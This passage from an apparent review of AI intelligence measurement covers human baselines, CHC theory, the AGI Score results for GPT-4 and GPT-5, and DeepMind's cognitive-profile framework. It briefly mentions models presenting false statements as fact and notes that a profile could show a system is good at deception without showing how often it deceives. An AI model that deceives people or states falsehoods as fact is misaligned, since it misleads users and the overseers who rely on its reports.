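Testers also have to measure the chosen group well, and they often report little about how they did so. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human results. Another 28% gave a human score but not the number of people behind it. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell.

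They then ran an experiment to find out how much such details matter. They gave people 960 questions from ten of these tests under four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it. In total, 153 people took part, including those in a follow-up that used the original answer options.

With two answer options per question, people got 66.9% right when they had a glimpse and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and took their time. On one of the ten tests, the difference was 24 points. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen beat the people who had a glimpse, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and took their time.

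A tester who wanted a fair comparison would be unlikely to choose the extreme 80-millisecond condition. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and letting people take their time, since this best matches how models take the tests. But testers could easily disagree about whether to show the question before or after the image, and that choice alone changed accuracy by about five points among people who could look for as long as they liked.

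The published human score on one test, V\*, was 98.95%, while people in the new experiment reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions. V\* asks about tiny details in large images, and the participants could not zoom in. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the experiment used fewer questions and only two answer options. Still, a model that scored 80% would be far below the published human score and far above the new one.

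The precision of a percentile also depends on how many people are in the comparison group. If a system outscores 10 people in a random sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its percentile runs from about the 27th to the 73rd. If it outscores 500 in a random sample of 1,000, the interval runs from about the 47th to the 53rd. A small sample can therefore show that a system is far better or far worse than most people, but it cannot show whether a system near the median is above or below it.

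A larger sample doesn't help if it consists of the wrong people. *Human participants in AI research* (2023), a set of guidelines, notes that recruiting whoever is easiest to reach costs less but makes the results generalize less well, so it asks researchers to report how they sampled. People who take online studies for money may be better than most at following instructions on a screen and worse at tasks that need patience.

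Effort is another source of error, because bored participants may click through a test they could have done well on, which makes a system's percentile too high. *ChatBench* (2025) describes two pilot studies in which online workers answered mathematics questions, one with a reward for correct answers and one without. Average accuracy was higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons, though the improvement was small and some of the comparisons involved people working with a chatbot. Many studies offer no such reward. In the neighbouring field of human-AI decision-making, *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) found 88 papers that described what they paid participants, and 41 mentioned only a base payment.

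Testers must also decide which tools people may use. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Morris and colleagues leave the question open but suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Identical rules can still have unequal effects. Martínez points out that the bar exam is closed-book for people, but that GPT-4 had trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

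Better reporting would solve part of this problem with little extra work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. With this information, readers could at least tell whether a model said to outperform people was compared with a dozen rushed volunteers or several hundred motivated adults.

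### Being above the median at everything

Requiring a system to do well on every ability at once creates a separate difficulty. One pattern that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten of their abilities. Few people would fit this description, although it sounds like a slightly better than average person.

By definition, half of people are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, the share above the median on all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 person in 1,024. People's abilities correlate, so the true share is larger. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share is exactly 1 in 11.

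The derivation assumes that each person has a general component *G* and ten specific components, *E*₁ to *E*₁₀, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The person's score on ability *i* is (*G* + *E*ᵢ)/√2. Any two scores share *G*, which accounts for half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5. A score is above the median when *G* + *E*ᵢ is greater than zero, which means *G* is greater than −*E*ᵢ. Because the curve is symmetric, −*E*ᵢ has the same distribution as *G*. The person is therefore above the median on all ten abilities exactly when *G* is the largest of eleven independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/11.

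The same argument gives the rest of the distribution. *G* is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven draws, so a person is equally likely to be above the median on none of the abilities, on one, on two, and so on up to ten. Calculations with the same model show how much the exact rule matters:

| Rule | Share of people who pass if abilities are independent | Share who pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
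|---|---|---|
| Above the median on at least 6 of 10 | 38% | 45% |
| Above the median on at least 8 of 10 | 5% | 27% |
| Above the median on all 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Above the 10th percentile on all 10 | 35% | 60% |
| Above the 99th percentile on all 10 | 1 in 10^20 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Burnell and colleagues correctly say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, but hardly any human could do the same. They also say that a system above all ten medians can match the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but the people who score below the system differ from one ability to the next. If the abilities had correlations of 0.5 with one another, a system exactly at every median would beat only 1 person in 11 on all ten, and another 1 in 11 would beat it on all ten.

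The fourth row of the table may be the most surprising, since even with substantial correlations, about 40% of people would be in the bottom tenth on at least one of the ten abilities. Neuropsychologists, who use batteries of tests to look for brain damage, have found the same thing in practice. In *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, 53% of participants scored more than one standard deviation below average on at least one of six tests of planning and self-control. The bell-curve model predicts about 65% for independent tests and 45% for tests with correlations of 0.5, so 53% is about what one would expect from ordinary people. For 52% of participants, the best and worst scores were at least two standard deviations apart. Some of this unevenness is measurement error, which would shrink if testers averaged several tests of each ability.

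*Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* concludes that, before diagnosing an impairment, clinicians should know how many low scores healthy people get. AI testers could take the same precaution. Burnell and colleagues plan to calculate a score for every person on every ability, so they could also report how many people in the sample pass whatever rule they apply to the AI system.

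An obvious objection to such rules is that most people would not count as generally intelligent under them. A test that 10 in 11 people fail seems to measure something other than general intelligence.

The usual reply is that the target is the range of human abilities, not a typical person. Burnell and colleagues say that a milestone would be a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and no individual has all of those to a high degree. There is also a practical reason for this standard. Someone with a poor sense of direction can avoid becoming a taxi driver and ask a friend to navigate. But if companies use a single system for millions of different jobs, a weakness in one ability will affect every job that requires it.

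This reply works for Burnell and colleagues, who never claim to describe an individual. It is less convincing for Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI by comparison with one well-educated adult and say that they test capabilities such people frequently have. Each capability may well be common, but a score of 100% requires nearly all of them together, and that combination could be very rare. They make some allowance for this, for example by giving full marks in science to a system that is proficient in two out of physics, chemistry and biology. But they have not tested how many well-educated adults would score 100%, or even 80%, so a system that scores 80% could be less versatile than almost all of them or more versatile than most.

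## The AGI Score and the human ability theory behind it

The ten abilities in the AGI Score come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human cognitive abilities into a hierarchy. Psychologists built the theory by studying which test scores correlate. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, especially on similar ones.

### How test scores become a list of abilities

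Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to turn this pattern into a list of abilities. Suppose several thousand people take nine tests, three of language, three of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns and three of memory. Any two tests of the same type correlate at 0.6, and any two of different types correlate at 0.3. The analyst looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations.

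Three factors fit the correlations, one for each type of test. If a factor accounts for 60% of the variance in each of its tests, any two of those tests will have a correlation of 0.6. But a language test and a memory test also have a correlation of 0.3, so the factors must be related. If *r* is the correlation between two factors, then 0.6 × *r* = 0.3, and *r* is 0.5. The analyst can repeat the procedure on the factors. One general factor that accounts for half the variance in each of the three would explain why they correlate. It would account for 30% of the variance in any single test. Whatever is distinctive about language, reasoning or memory would account for another 30%, and the remaining 40% would come from measurement error and whatever is specific to that test.

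CHC theory has the same three layers, with the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction (working out a rule from examples) at the bottom. John Carroll proposed the three layers in 1993 after factor-analysing a very large body of test results. *Giftedness* (2026), a review of research on gifted people, counts eight broad abilities and over 70 narrow ones in Carroll's version. A later version has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch.

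Raymond Cattell and John Horn had arrived at a similar set of broad abilities, but Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*. Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction that did not correspond to any real ability. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Correlations alone cannot settle this. In the example, a general factor would explain the correlations of 0.5, but they could also arise if good language helps children reason and good reasoning helps them remember.

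### Why test makers adopted it, and what critics say

*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) gives an insider's history. In 1986 Carroll and Horn met Richard Woodcock, a test designer, in Dallas. The meeting led to a new edition of the Woodcock-Johnson, the first individually administered battery organized around Cattell and Horn's broad abilities. In 1999 Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint name, mainly because the teams behind two batteries from the same publisher needed a common term for the model underlying both. McGrew compares the result to an arranged marriage. Carroll was annoyed that the name implied an agreement the theorists had never reached, and McGrew now prefers to speak of "CHC theories".

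The theory gave test designers a list of broad abilities to measure. Before that, psychologists had often interpreted intelligence tests using older theories that the tests had not been designed around. Designers could now use the list to see which abilities a battery missed, and examiners could fill a gap with a subtest from another battery. Hendrycks and colleagues report that almost all major individually administered intelligence tests moved towards CHC in the late 1990s and 2000s. They call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also refer readers to two critical papers from 2019, one by John Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

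Critics often say that the evidence for the theory is circular. The Woodcock-Johnson's designers used the theory to write the battery, then used its scores to support the theory. If a designer writes several tests of hearing because the theory has an auditory ability, factor analysis will probably find an auditory factor. Independent researchers have not always found the structure that the theory predicts, and McGill and Dombrowski (2019) cite a growing body of evidence against the claim that many modern tests fit the theory. Critics also object that CHC explains little and makes few testable predictions. A psychologist can use it to describe a child as weak in memory retrieval, but not to explain why. They also argue that no one has shown that it helps to identify or teach children with learning disabilities.

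McGrew, who worked on the Woodcock-Johnson, accepts that the charge of circularity had some merit in the early years but considers it moot now that many other researchers use and test the theory. The best evidence for CHC is an analysis of six batteries with data from more than 3,900 people, which supported the theory's classification of 65 out of 66 tests. The broad abilities are therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one battery. However, some of the agreement is expected because many modern tests were designed with CHC in mind, and the analysis doesn't address the complaint about explanation.

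These disputes matter less for the AGI Score than for a psychologist diagnosing a child. The score doesn't use *g* or explain why a system fails. It uses CHC mostly as a checklist to make sure that no large area of human cognition goes untested, and CHC is a good source for one because many people have spent a long time adding to it. The disputes about structure still affect the total, because if two of the ten abilities were really one, equal weights would count it twice.

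### From 16 broad abilities to ten

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the ten abilities from CHC's 16. According to the notes in *A Definition of AGI*, they dropped smell, touch, awareness of one's own movements, and motor skill. They also merged specialized knowledge into general knowledge, combined three types of speed into one, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, as in a recent revision of CHC. Dropping four abilities, losing three through mergers, and adding one through the split leaves ten. The split also makes long-term memory worth 20% of the total instead of 10%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the ten as what remains after leaving out six physical or sensory abilities, which gives the right number but simplifies the changes.

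Hendrycks and colleagues also changed what some abilities contain:

- Avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, earns 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval. Their notes name no matching narrow ability in CHC.
- The quality of a system's synthesized voice earns 3 of the 10 points for auditory processing, again with no counterpart in CHC.
- Mental imagery, which in people means picturing something, becomes the production of images and short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that these are different, and treat the output as a stand-in for imagination.
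- Movement time becomes skill with a virtual mouse, so that a system doesn't need a body.

Social skills are spread across several categories instead of having their own. Recognizing a facial expression counts as vision, for example, and working out what someone else believes counts as reasoning. McGrew does mention a recent proposal to add emotional intelligence to CHC.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper about how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, says the AGI Score has a stable core because its proponents cannot revise CHC, the theory it comes from. They had more freedom than this suggests. McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has helped revise CHC more than once, and the group decided which abilities to drop, merge and split. The 2026 paper does acknowledge that CHC leaves other decisions open, such as how to adapt human tests to machines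 and how to combine the results.

### What the tasks are and how graders score them

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10 percentage points, which they divide among narrower abilities. They chose equal weights because they do not know whether fluid reasoning predicts an AI's performance on many other tests, as it does for people. If it does, that might justify giving it more weight.

| Ability | How its 10 points divide | A sample task |
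|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Say what will probably happen to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Count the t's in "tennessee" |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Find the chance that a 10-seat plane with 12 reservations is overbooked |
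| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | Watch a film of up to three hours and answer questions about it |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | Recite a limerick after two days' worth of other experiences |
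| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Find Waldo in a crowded picture |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | Decide whether two drum rhythms are the same |
| Speed | Ten tasks worth 1 each | Close all the tabs in a browser window, one by one |

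The AGI Score is a list of task descriptions rather than a dataset that a computer can mark, and a person decides whether a system can do each task. Hendrycks and colleagues name existing benchmarks for many of the tasks, but passing a benchmark isn't always enough. Scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, earns both points for arithmetic, provided that the grader finds no sign of memorization. For image recognition, accuracy above 85% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is only a minimum. Some tasks, such as holding a conversation without long delays or interruptions, have no benchmark, so the grader has to test the system and judge the result.

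This makes the score harder to game, because graders can replace tests that become too easy or leak into training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions to catch models that have memorized the answers. The drawback is that two graders may disagree. If they disagreed about six of the one-point tasks, one might give a system 54% and the other 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect different people to publish their own estimates, but they do not report how closely independent graders agree.

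Many of the points are also all-or-nothing. A system gets 2 points for perception if it is proficient at one of five tasks, such as captioning images or spotting impossible events in a video, and 4 points if it is proficient at all five. A system that improves from one task to four gets no extra points. To get the 2 points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills such as mentally folding paper and reading a clock. A zero may mean the system cannot do the task at all, or it may mean the system just missed one of the thresholds.

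### The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. GPT-5 answered in its "Auto" mode.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Induction 2, adaptation 1 |
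| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Vision 3, sound 2, combinations 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | All 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Hallucinations 4, fluency 2 |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Perception 2, reasoning 2, generation 1, scanning 1 |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Voice 1, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
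| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **43** |

A third of the 30-point improvement came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could not take in images or sound. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning partly because of the thresholds. Deduction, for example, earns points only if a model matches the human accuracy of 86% on a logic benchmark.

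GPT-5 lost 43 points across eight abilities, and about 18 of them seem to come from trouble processing images and sound. It lost 10 points in visual and auditory processing and 6 for working memory involving images or sound. The 2 points it lost for induction probably belong with these. Graders test induction with Raven's matrices, once as pictures and once described in words. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that models did worse than most people on the pictures but better than most people on the descriptions. It also describes an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. The ten abilities are scored separately, but they depend on one another, and poor visual processing lowers a system's score in at least three of them.

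The zero for long-term memory storage follows from how these models work. Graders must test recall in a new session, often after two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, and without external tools such as internet search. A typical task is to teach the system a named, made-up cipher and later ask for a message in it. GPT-5 could follow such instructions within a conversation, but that counts as working memory. As Khoja and Hiscott explain, developers freeze a model once training ends, so it starts each session without anything it learned in the last one. Hendrycks and colleagues regard using very long prompts to carry old information forward as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides the weakness.

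GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score only 3% for speed, although they can read a book in seconds. Each of the ten speed tasks earns one point if the system is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult, so reading a thousand times faster earns no more than reading slightly faster. Both models earned the points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. The other seven tasks include reacting to a flash in a video, picking out the angriest of several voices and drawing circles with a mouse. GPT-4 could not do most of these, while GPT-5 could do more of them but too slowly to earn points. Thinking counts towards the time taken, and GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about trivial questions.

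### What newer models have changed

Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, quotes the same two totals. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also relies on the 2025 scores. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks newer models, but the dashboard averages benchmarks separately for text, vision and risk, and these averages cannot be converted into an AGI Score.

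The clearest progress is in adaptation, which is worth one point. The official test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. According to Forrester, Astra later scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and keeps its notes, and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory. A system that can work out the rules of new games this well would very probably pass the card-sorting test too.

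Avoiding hallucinations is worth more, at 4 points, but the evidence is less encouraging. A system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without searching the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%. Khoja and Hiscott noted in 2025 that Anthropic's models hallucinated far less, though still more than people do. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 led several important benchmarks but had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it could not.

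In vision, models were improving quickly when Khoja and Hiscott wrote. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. On MindCube, which asks how a scene would look from another position, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. The threshold for the AGI Score is 80% on SPACE and 90% on MindCube. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, gives a human score of about 95% on part of MindCube and says frontier models score far below that. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* describes a similar gap on a test of mental rotation and folding, where people score about 82%. Both pages date from July 2026 or earlier, and the second takes its results from the benchmark's original paper, so neither is good evidence about late-2026 models.

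Long-term memory is the largest gap, and the score there depends on what counts as part of the system. Todd expects GPT-5.4 in a harness that lets it work as an agent would score better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but gives no figure. If the notes a harness keeps do not count, Astra still loses what it learns when a session ends, and its storage score would probably remain at or near zero.

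Public evidence thus strongly supports adding only one of the 43 missing points. The true score of the best current model is probably well above 58%, because speed and vision were already improving in 2025 and models were close to several of the thresholds. But all-or-nothing scoring makes it hard to estimate how far above without grading the model.

Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. He gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers magazine later reshared Khoja and Hiscott's article, he added that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

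### Limits that Hendrycks and colleagues concede

The sample tasks are in English and assume familiarity with American culture. One is to give the next word of "White Christmas", and another is to name the president of the United States. Translators could adapt most of the tasks, but 3 of the 100 points are specifically for English usage. A well-educated adult in Brazil who speaks only Portuguese would lose those points, which is odd for a definition based on what well-educated adults can do.

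The knowledge tests are also selective, covering school and introductory college subjects such as biology, economics and art history, but not law, medicine or engineering. This is partly deliberate, since Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure general cognitive ability and not the specialized knowledge that makes someone employable. They therefore do not offer the score as a forecast of automation, and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition leaves out acting on one's own initiative but doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it shows its abilities only when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss this question.

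Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices, and that different tasks or weights would change the results. They think the total could be misleading even with equal weights, because a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting a system's score on each ability along with the total.

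## Cognitive profiles in place of a single total

In DeepMind's cognitive framework, Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten "faculties" and propose reporting how a system compares with people on each one. They call the set of ten results a cognitive profile and do not combine them into a total score.

### The ten faculties

The list draws on brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on test scores, so it is not another version of CHC theory. Eight of the faculties are basic, while problem solving and social cognition are composites that use several basic ones at once. Someone haggling over a used car, for example, has to read the seller's face, remember earlier offers and resist blurting out a higher price.

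The table gives an example of each faculty and its closest match in the AGI Score. The matches are approximate.

| Faculty | What it covers | Example | Closest match in the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sensory information | Recognizing a dog in a photograph | Visual and auditory processing, part of reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Pronouncing a sentence clearly | Parts of writing, visual and auditory processing, and speed |
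| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Following one voice in a noisy room | None; visual scanning is worth 1 point |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills | Picking up a card game by watching others | Long-term memory storage, adaptation |
| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information | Recalling the order of events at a wedding | General knowledge, long-term memory storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Working out why the lawn is wet | On-the-spot reasoning, part of mathematics |
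| Metacognition | Knowing and managing one's own thinking | Realizing that an answer is a guess | None; avoiding hallucinations is related |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Dropping a habit when the rules change | Working memory, planning, adaptation |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Fixing a program that crashes | Mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning |
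| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Negotiating a price | None; theory of mind is worth 2 points |
| Not a faculty | How quickly a system responds | Braking in time for a pedestrian | Speed |

DeepMind's list has separate categories for attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition, which the AGI Score lacks. School subjects count for less in DeepMind's list: mathematics, which is a tenth of the AGI Score, is only a part of reasoning and of problem solving, and general knowledge is a part of memory. GPT-5 earned 19 of its 57 AGI Score points from mathematics and general knowledge, so it would probably look less impressive in a DeepMind profile.

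Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed in the AGI Score, and faster chips might recover some of them without any change to the model. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to record response times on every faculty, since a self-driving car, for example, has to recognize a hazard in time to react.

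The list also leaves out creativity, because people disagree about what counts as a good creative product, though it includes some abilities that contribute to creativity, such as generating many different ideas. It omits a system's propensities too, meaning what the system tends to do rather than what it can do. A profile could therefore show that a system is good at deception, which is on the list as a social skill, but not how often it deceives anyone.

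Language models don't perfectly fit the categories of human cognition. They receive text directly as chunks of characters, while people have to see or hear it. Burnell and colleagues count direct text input as a separate kind of perception and expect an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

### From test results to a profile

Testers would first give the system several tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate its faculty as far as possible, because a system with a good memory could score poorly on a memory test full of difficult logic. The questions should be private. An independent organization should check the tasks and the results, because DeepMind builds AI systems and is also helping to write the tests.

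Next, a large sample of adults would take the same tests under the same conditions. Finally, for each faculty, testers would score every person and the system, then find the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The simplest way to get a faculty score is to combine the task results directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, which estimates the questions' difficulty and the test takers' ability together, might work better. In the theory's simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)), where *θ* is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. Testers can use this method to compare people who answered different questions, which helps because few volunteers would sit through a battery that covers all ten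 faculties.

Each percentile should come with an estimate of its uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty: badly designed tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and variation when a system repeats a task. Repeating the tasks more often reduces only the last. A narrow margin of error based on repeated runs could therefore mislead if, say, an attention test mostly measures eyesight.

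They illustrate the results with three hypothetical systems:

- One scores below the human median on at least one faculty. They conclude that it has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- Another scores above the median on all ten, and they expect it to do well in many real situations.
- The last is at the 99th percentile on all ten, or above the best person in the sample according to the caption of the accompanying figure. They say it can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

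Burnell and colleagues do not call any of these profiles AGI. The first is so broad that it includes both a system at the 49th percentile on attention and the 99th on everything else, and a system at the bottom on all ten. It would also include most people, since few are above the median on everything. "Significant weaknesses" is too strong a term for a score just below the median.

Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose a system is truly above the median on all ten faculties, but each measurement has an independent 5% chance of placing it below. About 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), at least one measurement will show a weakness that the system doesn't have.

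How much a weakness matters in practice is also uncertain. Burnell and colleagues plausibly think that a system that cannot plan would struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real work. They advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual job as well.

### The Kaggle competition and the first results

The day after the paper's date, DeepMind launched a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, to find tests for the faculties with the largest gaps. The competition had five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The two best entries in each track would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each, for a total of $200,000. DeepMind accepted entries from March 17 to April 16, 2026, and planned to announce the results on June 1.

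Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, describes a game in which the player either gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them later. Partway through, the goal changes. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a "critical mistake", and then kept building it.

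The example is good, but it also shows how hard it is to isolate a faculty. In DeepMind's list, noticing and correcting an error belong to metacognition, while switching to a new approach belongs to executive functions. To save money, zxsimon also programmed the farm game to award a win as soon as a model switched to the right strategy after the shift. The score therefore measures whether the model changes its plan, not whether it carries out the new one, although zxsimon found that models that switched almost always went on to win.

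Turn Bench lacks the kind of human comparison that Burnell and colleagues want. Five people tried the other set of games, a simplified Pokémon battle, and found them easy. That suggests some models have trouble with things most people can do, but five people are far too few to calculate a percentile. zxsimon also admits that the games don't closely resemble real work and that the scores may change with different prompts.

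Nobody appears to have published a profile comparing a real system with a large, representative human sample on all ten faculties. *AwarenessBench* (2026) does part of this by comparing language models with several groups of people, including high-school students. It reports that the best models match or exceed people on many functions but lag in metacognition and self-awareness. People's scores were close together, while the models' varied widely. A percentile would exaggerate small differences on a test like this, because a model that scored slightly below the human cluster would rank below almost everyone.

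In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 50 models and 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning. Many of the questions, such as who is most to blame when several people contributed to an accident, have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how well the models' average answers predicted people's average answers. The best models accounted for 59% of the variation in human answers on text experiments and 43% on video. When the researchers split the human participants in half, one half's average answers accounted for over 90% of the variation in the other's.

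These percentages measure agreement with people's answers, not ability, so a model that gave wiser judgements than most people would do badly. The human figure also comes from group averages, and one person's answers would normally fit the group less well. *CogGym* still exposes a difficulty for DeepMind's social cognition faculty. Testers can rank a system against people only if they can say which answers are better, and on many moral and social questions they can't.

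### Abilities that developers rarely test

DeepMind's choice of competition tracks has some outside support. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI's abilities are uneven because it learns from the products of human thought, such as text and images, and not from the thinking behind them. For example, someone who checks an essay and deletes a bad paragraph usually publishes only the final version. They list six poorly covered areas: metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (finding a new explanation for what one observes), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

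To see whether developers test these abilities, they collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and sorted them using an existing three-tier classification. The first tier contains abilities that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language. The second contains abilities in which it has made partial progress, such as planning. The third contains abilities that AI researchers have "rarely explored", such as cognitive flexibility and theory of mind. Almost all the benchmarks tested abilities no higher than the second tier. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which a model helps simulated customers.

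The third tier has few tests partly because it is defined by how little researchers have explored it. It also includes touch and the regulation of bodily functions, which chatbot developers have little reason to test. The survey is still useful as a list of what companies chose to report in late 2025, and the gaps it shows largely match those that Burnell and colleagues found.

Mineault and colleagues also looked for signs of missing metacognition in how AI performs on long tasks. If every step had the same probability *p* of success, a task of *n* steps would succeed with probability *p*^*n*. The task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time would then be 32% (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) of the length at which it succeeds half the time. The figure is about 20% for leading models since GPT-4 and 4% for people. People's success therefore declines much more gradually than the models' as tasks get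 longer, which they attribute to people noticing and recovering from mistakes.

Wide differences in skill among the people tested could also explain the gradual decline. The weakest would fail on short tasks and the strongest would succeed on long ones, so the success rate would fall gradually even if nobody ever corrected a mistake. A gradual decline also doesn't imply a high success rate. By the figures in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, people completed about 20% of 16-hour tasks, while Anthropic's Mythos completed 50%.

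Of the six areas, the argument has held up least well for cognitive flexibility. Mineault and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that people quickly work out unfamiliar rules while models struggle, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that evidence out of date. Their point about lifelong learning holds up much better, because Astra retains nothing between sessions.

### The OECD's nine scales

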